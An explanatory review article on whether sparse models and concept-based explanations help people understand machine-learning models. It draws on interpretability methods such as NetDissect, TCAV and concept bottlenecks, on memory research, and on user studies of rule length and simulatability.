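# Are sparse models easier for people to explain? The evidence, including studies of concept-based explanations

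## What are sparse models and concept-based explanations?

A sparse model is a machine-learning model in which most of the possible inputs, weights or internal units play no role in the answer. A dense model uses all or nearly all of them. A concept-based explanation describes a trained model in terms of properties with everyday names, such as "bed" or "striped". Much of the work on both is motivated by the hope that people can follow a model better when it, or its explanation, has fewer parts to keep track of.

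Well before deep learning, statisticians hoped that sparse models would be easier to interpret. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced a fitting method that tends to set some weights to exactly zero, and wrote in the summary that it "hence gives interpretable models". Twenty years later, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noted the common claim that sparse linear models are more interpretable than dense ones fitted to the same inputs. He doubted that linear models are inherently interpretable, since one with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

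### What can be sparse

The simplest case is a linear score:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, a number that describes the input. Each w is the weight of one feature, and b is a constant. A feature with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum.

An L1 penalty can set weights to exactly zero. It adds λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) to the error that the fitting procedure minimises. Each unit of weight adds λ to the total, however small the weight is, so a feature that reduces the error by less than λ per unit of weight ends up with a weight of exactly zero. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, which adds almost nothing for a tiny weight, so it keeps every predictor in the model, as Zou and Hastie pointed out in 2005.

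Researchers use "sparse" for at least four properties, and a model can have one without the others. In the oldest sense, a sparse model uses few input features. A credit score built from five facts about an applicant is sparse in this sense, and the whole model can be written on one line.

A deep network can be sparse in only its decision layer, the last linear layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. With few weights in that layer, each class depends on a handful of features. A dense network, possibly with millions of weights, still computes those features, and they may be hard to name.

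Other networks have only a few active units on any one input. One photograph might activate perhaps twenty units out of thousands, and the next photograph a different twenty. One example is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary.

Finally, training can keep most of the weights in the whole network at zero, so that each unit takes input from only a few others. Researchers usually call the result a weight-sparse model.

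Lipton distinguishes the total size of a model from the computation behind a single prediction. A decision tree may have a great many nodes, but any one case follows a short path from root to leaf. Similarly, in a model with few active units, one prediction may involve only twenty units, but a person who wants to understand the whole model still has to learn thousands.

### How a concept-based explanation is made

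To produce a concept-based explanation, an analyst starts with a trained model and a probe dataset, a collection of images or texts in which people have labelled the concepts. The probe dataset is usually different from the model's training data. The analyst runs the model on the probe dataset, records the outputs or the activity of internal units, and looks for a statistical relation between those records and the concept labels.

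Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used a simple version of this method as a baseline. They explained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One of their probe datasets was ADE20k, which has 19,733 images with labels for objects and their parts. They fitted a logistic regression (a linear score converted into a probability) to predict the network's output from the concepts present in each image, with an L1 penalty to keep the list of concepts short. They varied the strength of the penalty to produce explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. The regression uses only the labels and the network's outputs, not the network's internals.

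Four better-known methods use more of the network's interior.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced NetDissect, a method for naming single neurons after the concepts they respond to. Its probe dataset, Broden, merges several image collections, most of them labelled pixel by pixel, and covers 1,197 concepts. For each neuron, the method finds the 0.5 percent of image positions across the dataset where the neuron responds most strongly. For each concept, it then divides the area that these positions share with the concept's labelled regions by the total area that either covers. The neuron takes the name of the best-matching concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04, a low threshold. Bau and colleagues asked paid raters about neurons that people had found interpretable in one network. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71 percent of NetDissect's names and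 91 percent of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron scores badly if it responds to something outside Broden's vocabulary, however clear its meaning.

TCAV measures whether one chosen concept matters to one class. In the method of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the analyst collects examples of the concept, for instance 30 photographs of striped things, along with a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activations they produce in one layer of the network. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards "striped". For each photograph of a zebra, the method computes how fast the zebra score h changes as the activations a move in that direction:

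sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in nine out of ten photographs, but the TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the increase. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

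Interpretable Basis Decomposition, from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, takes apart the decision layer. In that layer each class has a list of weights, w, and the class score comes from multiplying w with the activations for an image. The method trains a detector for each of 660 Broden concepts, which gives every concept a direction q in the same space, and then writes the class weights as a sum of concepts and a remainder r:

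w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + r

The method adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that leaves the smallest remainder. It allows only positive coefficients because Zhou and colleagues consider negated concepts harder to understand. Each term then accounts for a share of an image's score. For a photograph that a network classified as "topiary garden", the concept "hedge" supplied 21.0 percent of the score, "palm" 7.6 percent, "tail" 6.6 percent, and four other named concepts smaller shares. The unnamed remainder supplied 46.0 percent.

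A concept bottleneck model has the form f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concept scores and f predicts the answer from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used 10 clinical findings, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to tell apart 200 species of bird. They trained f on the true concept labels, on the scores g had predicted, or together with g. When f and g were trained together, the bird model misclassified 19.9 percent of photographs, against 17.5 percent for an ordinary network, while the x-ray model did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that score and get a new grade. Early models of this type needed a concept label for every training image, but image-text models such as CLIP have since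 removed that requirement, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026).

### A bedroom in 37 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues give a complete example, in which a weighted sum of 37 concepts explains a scene classifier's label of "bedroom" for a photograph. The largest weights by magnitude are +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee-table, +1.3 for sky, −1.3 for sofa and −1.0 for drinking-glass, and the smallest are −0.1 for spotlight and flower. Fourteen of the weights are positive and 23 are negative.

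Each x in this sum is 1 if the concept is in the picture and 0 if it is absent, so the score is simply the total of the weights of whatever is present. (A fitted sum may also have a constant, which would shift every picture's score equally; the arithmetic here leaves it out.) Suppose that a photograph shows a bed, a windowpane, a television and a chair, and none of the other 33 concepts:

4.2 + 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.8 = 3.3

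Without the bed, the score would be −0.9. A photograph of a living room with a sofa, a coffee table, a television and a windowpane scores −1.3 − 1.5 − 0.9 + 0.8 = −2.9. Every other class has its own list of weights, and the explanation predicts the class with the highest score.

For a real photograph, a reader has to check all 37 concepts, and skipping those with small weights is risky. Eleven of the negative weights are 0.4 or smaller in size, but together they add up to 3.0. If the first photograph also contained the eleven objects with these weights, its score would fall from 3.3 to 0.3.

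The signs of the weights also need careful interpretation. Sky raises the bedroom score by more than a windowpane does, and a curtain lowers it. Each weight describes how a concept is associated with the network's output in the probe dataset, given the other concepts in the sum, so it can change when the list of concepts changes. In Lipton's medical example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency.

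### Simulatability and faithfulness

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output from its explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it with two tasks. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict what the model will do when the input changes. Hase and Bansal first measured how well people predicted without explanations, so they could attribute any later improvement to the explanations. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped with the counterfactual task, which is a reason to measure preference and understanding separately.

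Lipton applies the same word to the model itself, and more strictly, requiring that a person be able to work through every calculation from the input and weights in reasonable time. A patient reader could do this for the bedroom sum, but not for the network it explains.

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can predict the output without using the explanation. If a language model could have predicted the output from the input alone, its success is not evidence that the explanation helped anyone.

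Faithfulness is how far an explanation matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. If the task has only two possible answers, a user who knows the right one can also tell from the highlights which answer the model gave, so the explanation is highly simulatable even though it is completely unfaithful.

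An explanation can also be faithful but unusable. A printout of every weight in a network and the order of the calculations describes exactly what the network computes, but nobody could use it to predict an output in reasonable time. Shortening the printout makes it easier to use but less exact. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is by definition an approximation that loses information, and they propose grading faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than as a yes-or-no verdict.

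Researchers disagree about how separate simulatability and faithfulness are. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior* (2026) reports a view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. The highlighting example is evidence against treating the two as interchangeable, since good predictions there come from a signal unrelated to the model's reasons.

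Faithfulness is also harder to measure. Nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating those tests an open problem, partly because their results can differ between tasks and models. An obvious test for the bedroom sum is to count how often it picks the same class as the network on labelled photographs. Each disagreement proves that the sum departs from the network, but agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the network may have responded to something that usually appears with a bed rather than to the bed itself.

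## Why would fewer parts be easier to understand?

People can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, and anyone who works through a model by hand has to deal with every part of it. Advocates of sparse models conclude that a person can understand a model with a few parts but not one with hundreds. Decades of laboratory evidence support the limit on memory, but applying it to machine-learning models requires further inferences, some of which are weaker than they look.

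The best-known advocate is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that decisions in fields such as criminal justice and medicine should rely on models people can read, rather than opaque models explained afterwards. For data in tables, where each column has a meaning, she considered sparsity a useful measure of interpretability because people can handle only about five to nine things at once. But she held that what counts as interpretable depends on the field, so she didn't offer sparsity as a definition.

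### How many things people can hold in mind

The figure of seven goes back to George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which reviewed two kinds of experiment. In one, a listener hears a single tone from a known set and has to identify it. Listeners conveyed about 2.5 bits of information per judgement, which is equivalent to identifying about six equally likely tones without error. In the other, a person hears a list of items and repeats it at once, and most people manage about seven. Miller suspected that the similarity between the two results was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" and did not claim that they had a common cause.

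He also pointed out that people can hold more items by grouping them into larger familiar units, called chunks. In an example from *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, someone who recognises the numbers 911, 007, 101 and 123 can hold their twelve digits as four chunks.

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, put the limit at three to five chunks and regarded Miller's seven as a rough estimate. Much of the gap comes from what experimenters allow people to do. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* explains that Cowan's figure applies when an experiment minimises grouping and help from long-term memory. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* summarises experiments by Chen and Cowan in which the limit varied with the conditions. When people had to repeat words in the right order, they did about as well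 with eight single words as with four learned pairs, which suggests a limit of eight words. When the scoring was lenient about order, they did about as well with six learned pairs as with six single words, which suggests a limit of six chunks. When the experimenters stopped people from silently rehearsing the list, recall fell to about three chunks, however long the list was.

How much people can recall also depends on the material. They can recall around eight digits and close to six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes, according to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*. Expertise may matter too, since a cardiologist may remember a set of findings as one chunk when a patient has to remember it as five. So none of these studies gives a fixed limit on the number of parts a model should have.

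Remembering items is also easier than working out how they affect one another. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested this with 30 academic staff and graduate students experienced with the kind of data used. Participants completed sentences describing bar graphs. In a two-way interaction, the preference for fresh over frozen cakes might be larger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, how much larger it is depends on a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing. The researchers kept the amount of text and the number of bars as equal as they could, for example by comparing two separate two-way problems with one three-way problem. The main difference was then how many variables people had to consider together.

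People were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Halford and colleagues concluded that the limit is about four variables. University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford warned there that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving some factors out. A reader of the 37-concept bedroom sum might likewise ignore the small weights.

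### From memory to models

A person who calculates a linear score by hand does one multiplication and one addition for each feature with a nonzero weight, so a score with fewer of these features takes less work. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) treats an explanation as a series of steps that starts with every weight at zero and changes one weight at a time. The smallest number of steps needed to reach the finished model is again its number of nonzero weights.

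That count measures labour, whereas the experiments measured how much people can hold or combine at one moment. In a weighted sum, each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features, so a reader can take them one by one and remember only the running total. With pencil and paper, a reader could work through even forty features, though it would be tedious. Halford's limit applies where the effect of one feature depends on the values of others. A model with four features and every possible interaction among them has up to fifteen terms: four for single features, six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four together. Such a model has few features but is still about as much as an experienced adult can follow, while a much longer sum without interactions may be within that limit.

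The memory limit matters more when the reader wants to understand the model as a whole, for instance to judge which change to an application would have turned a refusal into an approval. The reader then has to keep the main weights in mind and compare them, because working through one case at a time doesn't give an overview.

Sparsity also has an advantage that does not depend on memory. People usually explain a prediction by naming a few main reasons, and with a sparse model those reasons can account for nearly all of it. If every contribution to a score is equal, an explanation that names five of them covers 83 percent of a score with six contributions, but only 5 percent of a score with 100.

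A short list can summarise a dense model well if the contributions are unequal enough. If each contribution is half the size of the one before, the five largest supply about 97 percent of the total, even if the model has hundreds of nonzero weights. But when Zhou and colleagues decomposed the score for a photograph of a topiary garden, seven named concepts still left 46 percent of the score in an unnamed remainder. A short summary needs contributions to be concentrated in a few parts, and setting most weights to zero is one way to achieve that.

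### Few parts can still be hard parts

Lipton argues that a large linear model can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also asks whether each input means anything to a person. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, such as a ratio of two averages over different time windows, while the networks can work from raw or lightly processed data. An analyst who picks the linear model then gets a simple formula but inputs that are hard to interpret.

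The objection about size applies to large linear models, and an advocate of sparsity can accept it. The objection about inputs is harder for the advocate to answer, because removing features does not make the remaining ones meaningful. If a model has five engineered features with opaque definitions, each may take several chunks of memory to hold, so the number of weights understates how much the reader must remember.

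Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, give several examples of short descriptions that are poor explanations. One, from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, tells a driver to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets with a president's name. At each junction, the driver has to check whether a number is prime and search a list of presidents. Another is a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone could apply it, but it fits nothing people know about weather.

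### Which of two similar features stays in?

Sparse fitting can also select features arbitrarily. Zou and Hastie noted in 2005 that when several features are highly correlated, a fit with an L1 penalty tends to keep one of them and drop the rest, with little to determine which one stays. For example, if x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, the score depends only on the sum of their weights, so the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) give the same predictions and incur the same penalty of 2λ. When features are almost identical, small chance variations in the data determine which one stays, and a second sample from the same population could lead to different features being selected.

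The choice can also change the signs of the remaining weights, as in Lipton's vaccination example. Bertsimas and colleagues use a small example in which a model predicts a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

All three quantities are standardised. Heavier children are generally older, yet weight has a negative coefficient, because among children of the same height the heavier ones tend to be younger. A model refitted without height also describes these children correctly, but its coefficient for weight is about +0.97, as the figures above imply.

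The order of presentation also matters. With both coefficients at zero, the mean squared error is 2.04. Introducing height first lowers it to 1.13, and adding weight lowers it to 0.25. Introducing weight first, with its coefficient of −0.94, raises the error to 4.74, and adding height then lowers it. Both routes have two steps, so they are equally easy if we only count parts, but the second starts with a misleading step. A three-step route that starts with a height coefficient of 1.70 and adjusts it later lowers the error to 0.60 in the first step, and is arguably easier to follow even though it is longer.

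How much the arbitrary selection matters depends on what the sparse model is for. If a bank scores applicants with it directly, applicants can learn from its list of features what determines their scores. But the list is a poor guide to what causes people to default. It can also be a poor guide to how another model works. For example, a sparse sum can put all the weight on "bed" even though the network it is meant to explain responds mainly to the pillows that come with it. Zou and Hastie's remedy, the elastic net, adds a penalty on squared weights, which tends to keep correlated features in the model together but makes the list longer.

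### Simple and complex causes

Psychologists have found some evidence that people prefer shorter explanations, as advocates of sparsity might argue, and at least as much evidence against it. In Lombrozo's experiments on diseases among aliens, summarised in *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024), people generally preferred an explanation with fewer causes, but when they had information about probabilities, they chose the more probable explanation even if it was more complex.

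Johnson and colleagues accounted for such shifts with an "opponent heuristic". By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation H after seeing evidence E is proportional to a product:

P(H | E) ∝ P(H) × P(E | H)

According to the theory, people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence, since several causes have more ways to produce each effect. The two cues therefore favour opposite explanations. Suppose that one disease has a prior probability of 10 percent and would produce a patient's symptoms 30 percent of the time, while a combination of two diseases has a prior of 4 percent and would produce them 90 percent of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.030 for the single disease and 0.036 for the combination, so the combination is slightly more probable. In the experiments, people tended to favour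 complex explanations when causes did not reliably produce their effects, and they preferred simple explanations more strongly for physical systems than for social ones.

Lim and Oppenheimer proposed that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. They wrote scenarios with either one relevant detail or three. Satisfaction rose with the complexity of the explanation in both cases, but faster for events with three details. Zemla and colleagues had people rate explanations written for the public, including answers from a Reddit forum devoted to simple explanations. Raters gave higher marks to longer explanations with more causal mechanisms.

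These studies concern the causes of events, and a weight in a linear score is not necessarily a cause. Still, they give reason to doubt that a reader who asks why a model made a prediction will prefer the shortest answer.

### Do people find short rules more convincing?

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the assumption on rules from machine-learning programs. They made 158 pairs, each with a shorter and a longer rule that covered roughly the same number of cases. In one pair, both rules classified a mushroom as edible. The shorter rule had one condition, about the mushroom's odour, while the longer one required a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it, on a five-step scale. The researchers chose topics that the workers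 could understand but probably could not check.

The study used Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure the association between the rules' difference in length and people's preferences. A positive value means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| What the rules predict | Rule pairs | Judgements | τ | p | τ after extra test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident rates | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 | not reported |
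| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 | not reported |
| Edible or poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | < 0.001 | 0.28 |

People did not prefer the short rules on any topic, and on two topics they preferred the longer ones. The strongest result rests on only ten pairs of mushroom rules. The analysis also treats each judgement as a separate data point, although many workers gave several, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

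A known error in reasoning may help explain the preference. Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman named Linda, and 85 percent of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some people may misread "and", which in everyday English can also combine two groups, as in "he invited friends and colleagues".

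Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with extra test questions that people could answer only if they read "and" in the logical sense. They report the correlations for the two topics on which people had preferred longer rules. The preference disappeared for cities and remained for mushrooms. With the new questions, the share of workers who failed the entry quiz also rose, from 11 to 31 percent for cities and from 13 to 44 percent for mushrooms. Those who passed may have been more careful readers, which could also explain the change for cities.

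Preferring a longer rule need not be a mistake. Extra conditions make a rule apply to fewer cases, but longer rules tend to be right about a larger share of the cases they cover. In a further experiment on films, Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how many films each rule covered and what share it got right. People favoured rules with a higher share of correct predictions (τ = 0.24), and the number of films made no significant difference. A program that displays these figures may therefore push its users towards longer rules.

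A longer rule can also answer a different question. "It has a trunk" is enough to distinguish an elephant from all other animals, but someone who wants to know what elephants are like will prefer a list that includes size, grey skin, tusks and big ears. Earlier studies reviewed by Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the subject also matters. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred to see the weights for every attribute. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students compared models and found larger ones easier to understand for labour agreements, which they were likely to know something about, and smaller ones easier to understand for prescribing contact lenses.

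### More detail, up to a point

Blom and colleagues found that people's preference for detail has a limit. They worked with a reasoning program that draws conclusions such as "this vessel was fishing illegally" and records all its logical steps. They wrote three procedures for shortening the record. One removes trivial logic and repeated facts, another removes the general rules that link facts to conclusions, and the last removes background knowledge. All the material was relevant to the program's conclusion.

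In an online study, people generally rated longer explanations higher than shorter ones. Each participant compared six pairs of explanations, drawn from 18 scenarios about weather and illegal activity at sea, and rated both explanations in a pair on five statements about understanding, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trust. In 10 of 18 pairs, the difference was significant on all five statements, though at a threshold of p < 0.1, which is looser than the usual 0.05. The researchers analyzed responses from 111 of 123 people, excluding the rest as careless.

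The complete record did no better than a version without the trivial logic, and 65 percent of the people who compared them said the complete record added nothing. About 75 percent said the same about some of the background knowledge, which in one scenario included the fact that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25. But many participants valued the general rules because they showed how the facts fitted together. Five people with a defence background had similar reactions.

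This experiment changed length and content together, so it can't show that people want more parts regardless of their content. The comments suggest that they wanted the missing links in an argument and didn't want facts they already knew. By that standard, a model is better when it omits facts people already know, but a sparse model that omits a connecting step may be worse than a longer one.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) shortened explanations by narrowing the question. His agents are programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. If an agent is asked why it fetched its own staff card to get coffee, the full answer has six parts, including a colleague's absence and a preference for kitchen coffee over the shop's. If it is asked the contrastive question of why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the answer needs only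 two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred its own. Across 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical length of contrastive explanations stayed roughly flat as full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

Winikoff then gave people six scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant difference in the remaining two. In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. A person who had never thought of tossing it would not have been told the reason that mattered.

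The results for trust were more consistent. On a five-point scale, people who saw contrastive explanations had a median trust of 3.5 in the robot and 3.67 in the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 for those who saw full explanations. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who saw no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who saw none.

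### Liking an explanation and being able to use it

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility, which is close to simulatability. They consider one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. By this definition, a model that always predicts the most common outcome is as comprehensible as possible, but hardly anyone would find it convincing as an explanation.

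Their mushroom rules could differ in the same way. A person sorting a basket by the short rule only has to check for one odour, while the long rule requires four checks of every mushroom. The workers who found the long rule more plausible didn't sort any mushrooms, so their answers don't show which rule leads to fewer mistakes. Blom and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they studied people's preferences, not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

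Winikoff's participants rated their own understanding. This is closer to measuring whether people can use an explanation, but it still depends on how well they judge themselves. Contrastive explanations raised the ratings significantly in only one of six scenarios. If the explanations made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one significant result about 26 percent of the time.

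Higher trust is no better a sign of understanding. The robot and the drone behaved sensibly in every scenario, so people who trusted them more judged them more accurately. If a system sometimes fails, the same rise in trust could lead people to overlook its errors. A useful explanation would have to lower their trust when the system is wrong.

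## Do people do better with small models?

People do better with small models only at some tasks. They can predict a small model's output more accurately than a large one's, as long as they can see how the model calculates it, and they apply short sets of rules faster than long ones. But experiments have not found that people follow good predictions more closely when a model is small and visible. Seeing a model's weights can also make people worse at correcting a large mistake by the model.

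The largest study of these questions is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

### Apartment prices from two features or eight

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. They saw eight facts about each apartment: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers fitted two models to sales from 2013 to 2015. The smaller one used only bathrooms and floor area:

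price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, the smaller model predicts $840,000. The larger model kept the smaller model's three numbers and added weights for the other six features, which changed the prediction by less than $100,000 for every apartment in the study. The researchers rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, used only apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched.

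One group of participants had no model. The others each saw the predictions of one of the two models, with or without its weights. On the apartments where the models agreed, everyone with a model saw the same prediction, so any difference between these groups came from how the researchers presented the model, not from its accuracy.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. For each of ten practice apartments, they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the actual price. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere. Its results were nearly the same.

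### Predicting the model's output

The guesses about the model measure simulatability. In both experiments, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed more accurately than the other groups (p < 0.001). People who saw the eight-feature model with its weights guessed least accurately, behind even those who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the comparison with people who saw no weights, but it came out the same way in both experiments.

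A pilot study also suggested that people had learned the small model. Participants priced each new apartment before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature model's weights on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the prediction, probably because they were already using the formula.

*Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, 2022) tested the same ability with concept bottleneck models, which scored bird species from attributes such as wing colour. It compared three explanations of a prediction: the largest terms of a linear model, the largest terms of a polynomial that also includes pairs of attributes, and a linear approximation of a neural network, made with a method called LIME.

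Participants studied eight photographs with explanations, four for each of two species. They then saw five explanations without photographs and had to say which species the model had predicted. With seven terms per explanation, they were right 71 percent of the time for the polynomial, 67 percent for the linear model and 65 percent for LIME, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The polynomial's lead over the linear model was only just significant (p = 0.038 in a one-sided test), while its lead over LIME was clearer (p = 0.0002). The polynomial did best on this measure even though its explanations contained more information. On average, 3.1 of its seven terms were pairs, so its explanations mentioned about ten attributes, counting repeats.

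Dubey and colleagues also varied the number of terms for the polynomial and for LIME. People scored best with seven terms in both cases, and worse with longer lists. The match with Miller's seven may be a coincidence, because a pair of attributes counts as one term but may take up more than one place in memory. The best length probably also depends on the choice people face. Some pairs of species, such as the Baltimore oriole and the Pacific loon, look so different that a few attributes are enough to tell them apart. Someone choosing among all 200 species in the dataset might need a longer list.

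The researchers changed the length of the list but not the size of the model, so a short list left out part of the score. The experiment is therefore evidence about how much of an explanation to display, not how small the model should be. The researchers also dropped everyone who got the first of the five answers wrong. About half of guessers would get that answer right, so some of the remaining scores may still come from people who were guessing.

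Longer explanations have sometimes helped people learn how a system works. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which the completeness of explanations was important for building an accurate picture of a recommendation system.

### Short rules are faster to apply

Lage and colleagues measured how long people take to apply rules of different lengths. Their study extended earlier experiments by an overlapping team, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Both studies used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, as explanations. One rule might be that an alien wants dairy or vegetables when it is calm, or when it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. The researchers used aliens so that nobody could rely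 on what they already knew about food. A second version of each experiment replaced the foods with medicines and kept the same logical structure.

Narayanan and colleagues showed people some facts about an alien, a set of rules and a recommendation, and asked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Lage and colleagues kept this task and added two more. In one, people made the recommendation themselves, and in the other, they decided whether changing one fact would change the answer.

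Both studies varied the rules in the same ways:

- the number of lines, from 2 to 10;
- the number of terms in each rule's outcome, either 2 or 5;
- the number of new concepts, from 1 to 5;
- how often the same condition appeared in different rules, up to 5 times.

A new concept is a condition defined within the rules. For example, the first line might define "windy" as when the alien is coughing or checking the news. In some questions the concept had a name and its own line, while in others the full condition was written out wherever a rule needed it.

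The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, counting only correct answers. The 2019 figures cover all three tasks.

| Change to the rules | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicines | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in the outcomes | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
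| New concepts left without a name | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Longer rules took people more time in every column, but how much more depended on what was added. A new concept added more time than an extra line. Repetition added little, and in 2019 its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Removing a concept therefore helps people apply rules quickly more than removing a repeated condition does, although both make the rules shorter.

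The researchers had expected names to save time, but people were faster without them. Lage and colleagues suggest that a named concept may force people to find two lines, one that defines the concept and one that uses it, instead of one long line. A name may also be less useful when people have only just learned it. The theory of chunks concerns units that people already know, and participants had known "windy" in this sense for a few minutes at most. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which concepts that people recognised sometimes saved them time.

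Accuracy barely changed. In the 2018 study, it fell slightly with more lines in the medical version (p = 0.0001) but rose slightly with more new concepts (p = 0.0004). In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on it. Both teams attribute this to their instructions, which told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could take longer over harder rules and still get the right answer. In pilot studies, when the researchers asked for quick answers or set a time limit, accuracy was much lower. People using long rules under time pressure might therefore make more mistakes.

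The choice of participants had a similar effect. Both teams excluded people who failed practice questions, which left 452 of 600 participants in 2018 and 367 of 900 in 2019. This may have removed the people most likely to make mistakes with long rules.

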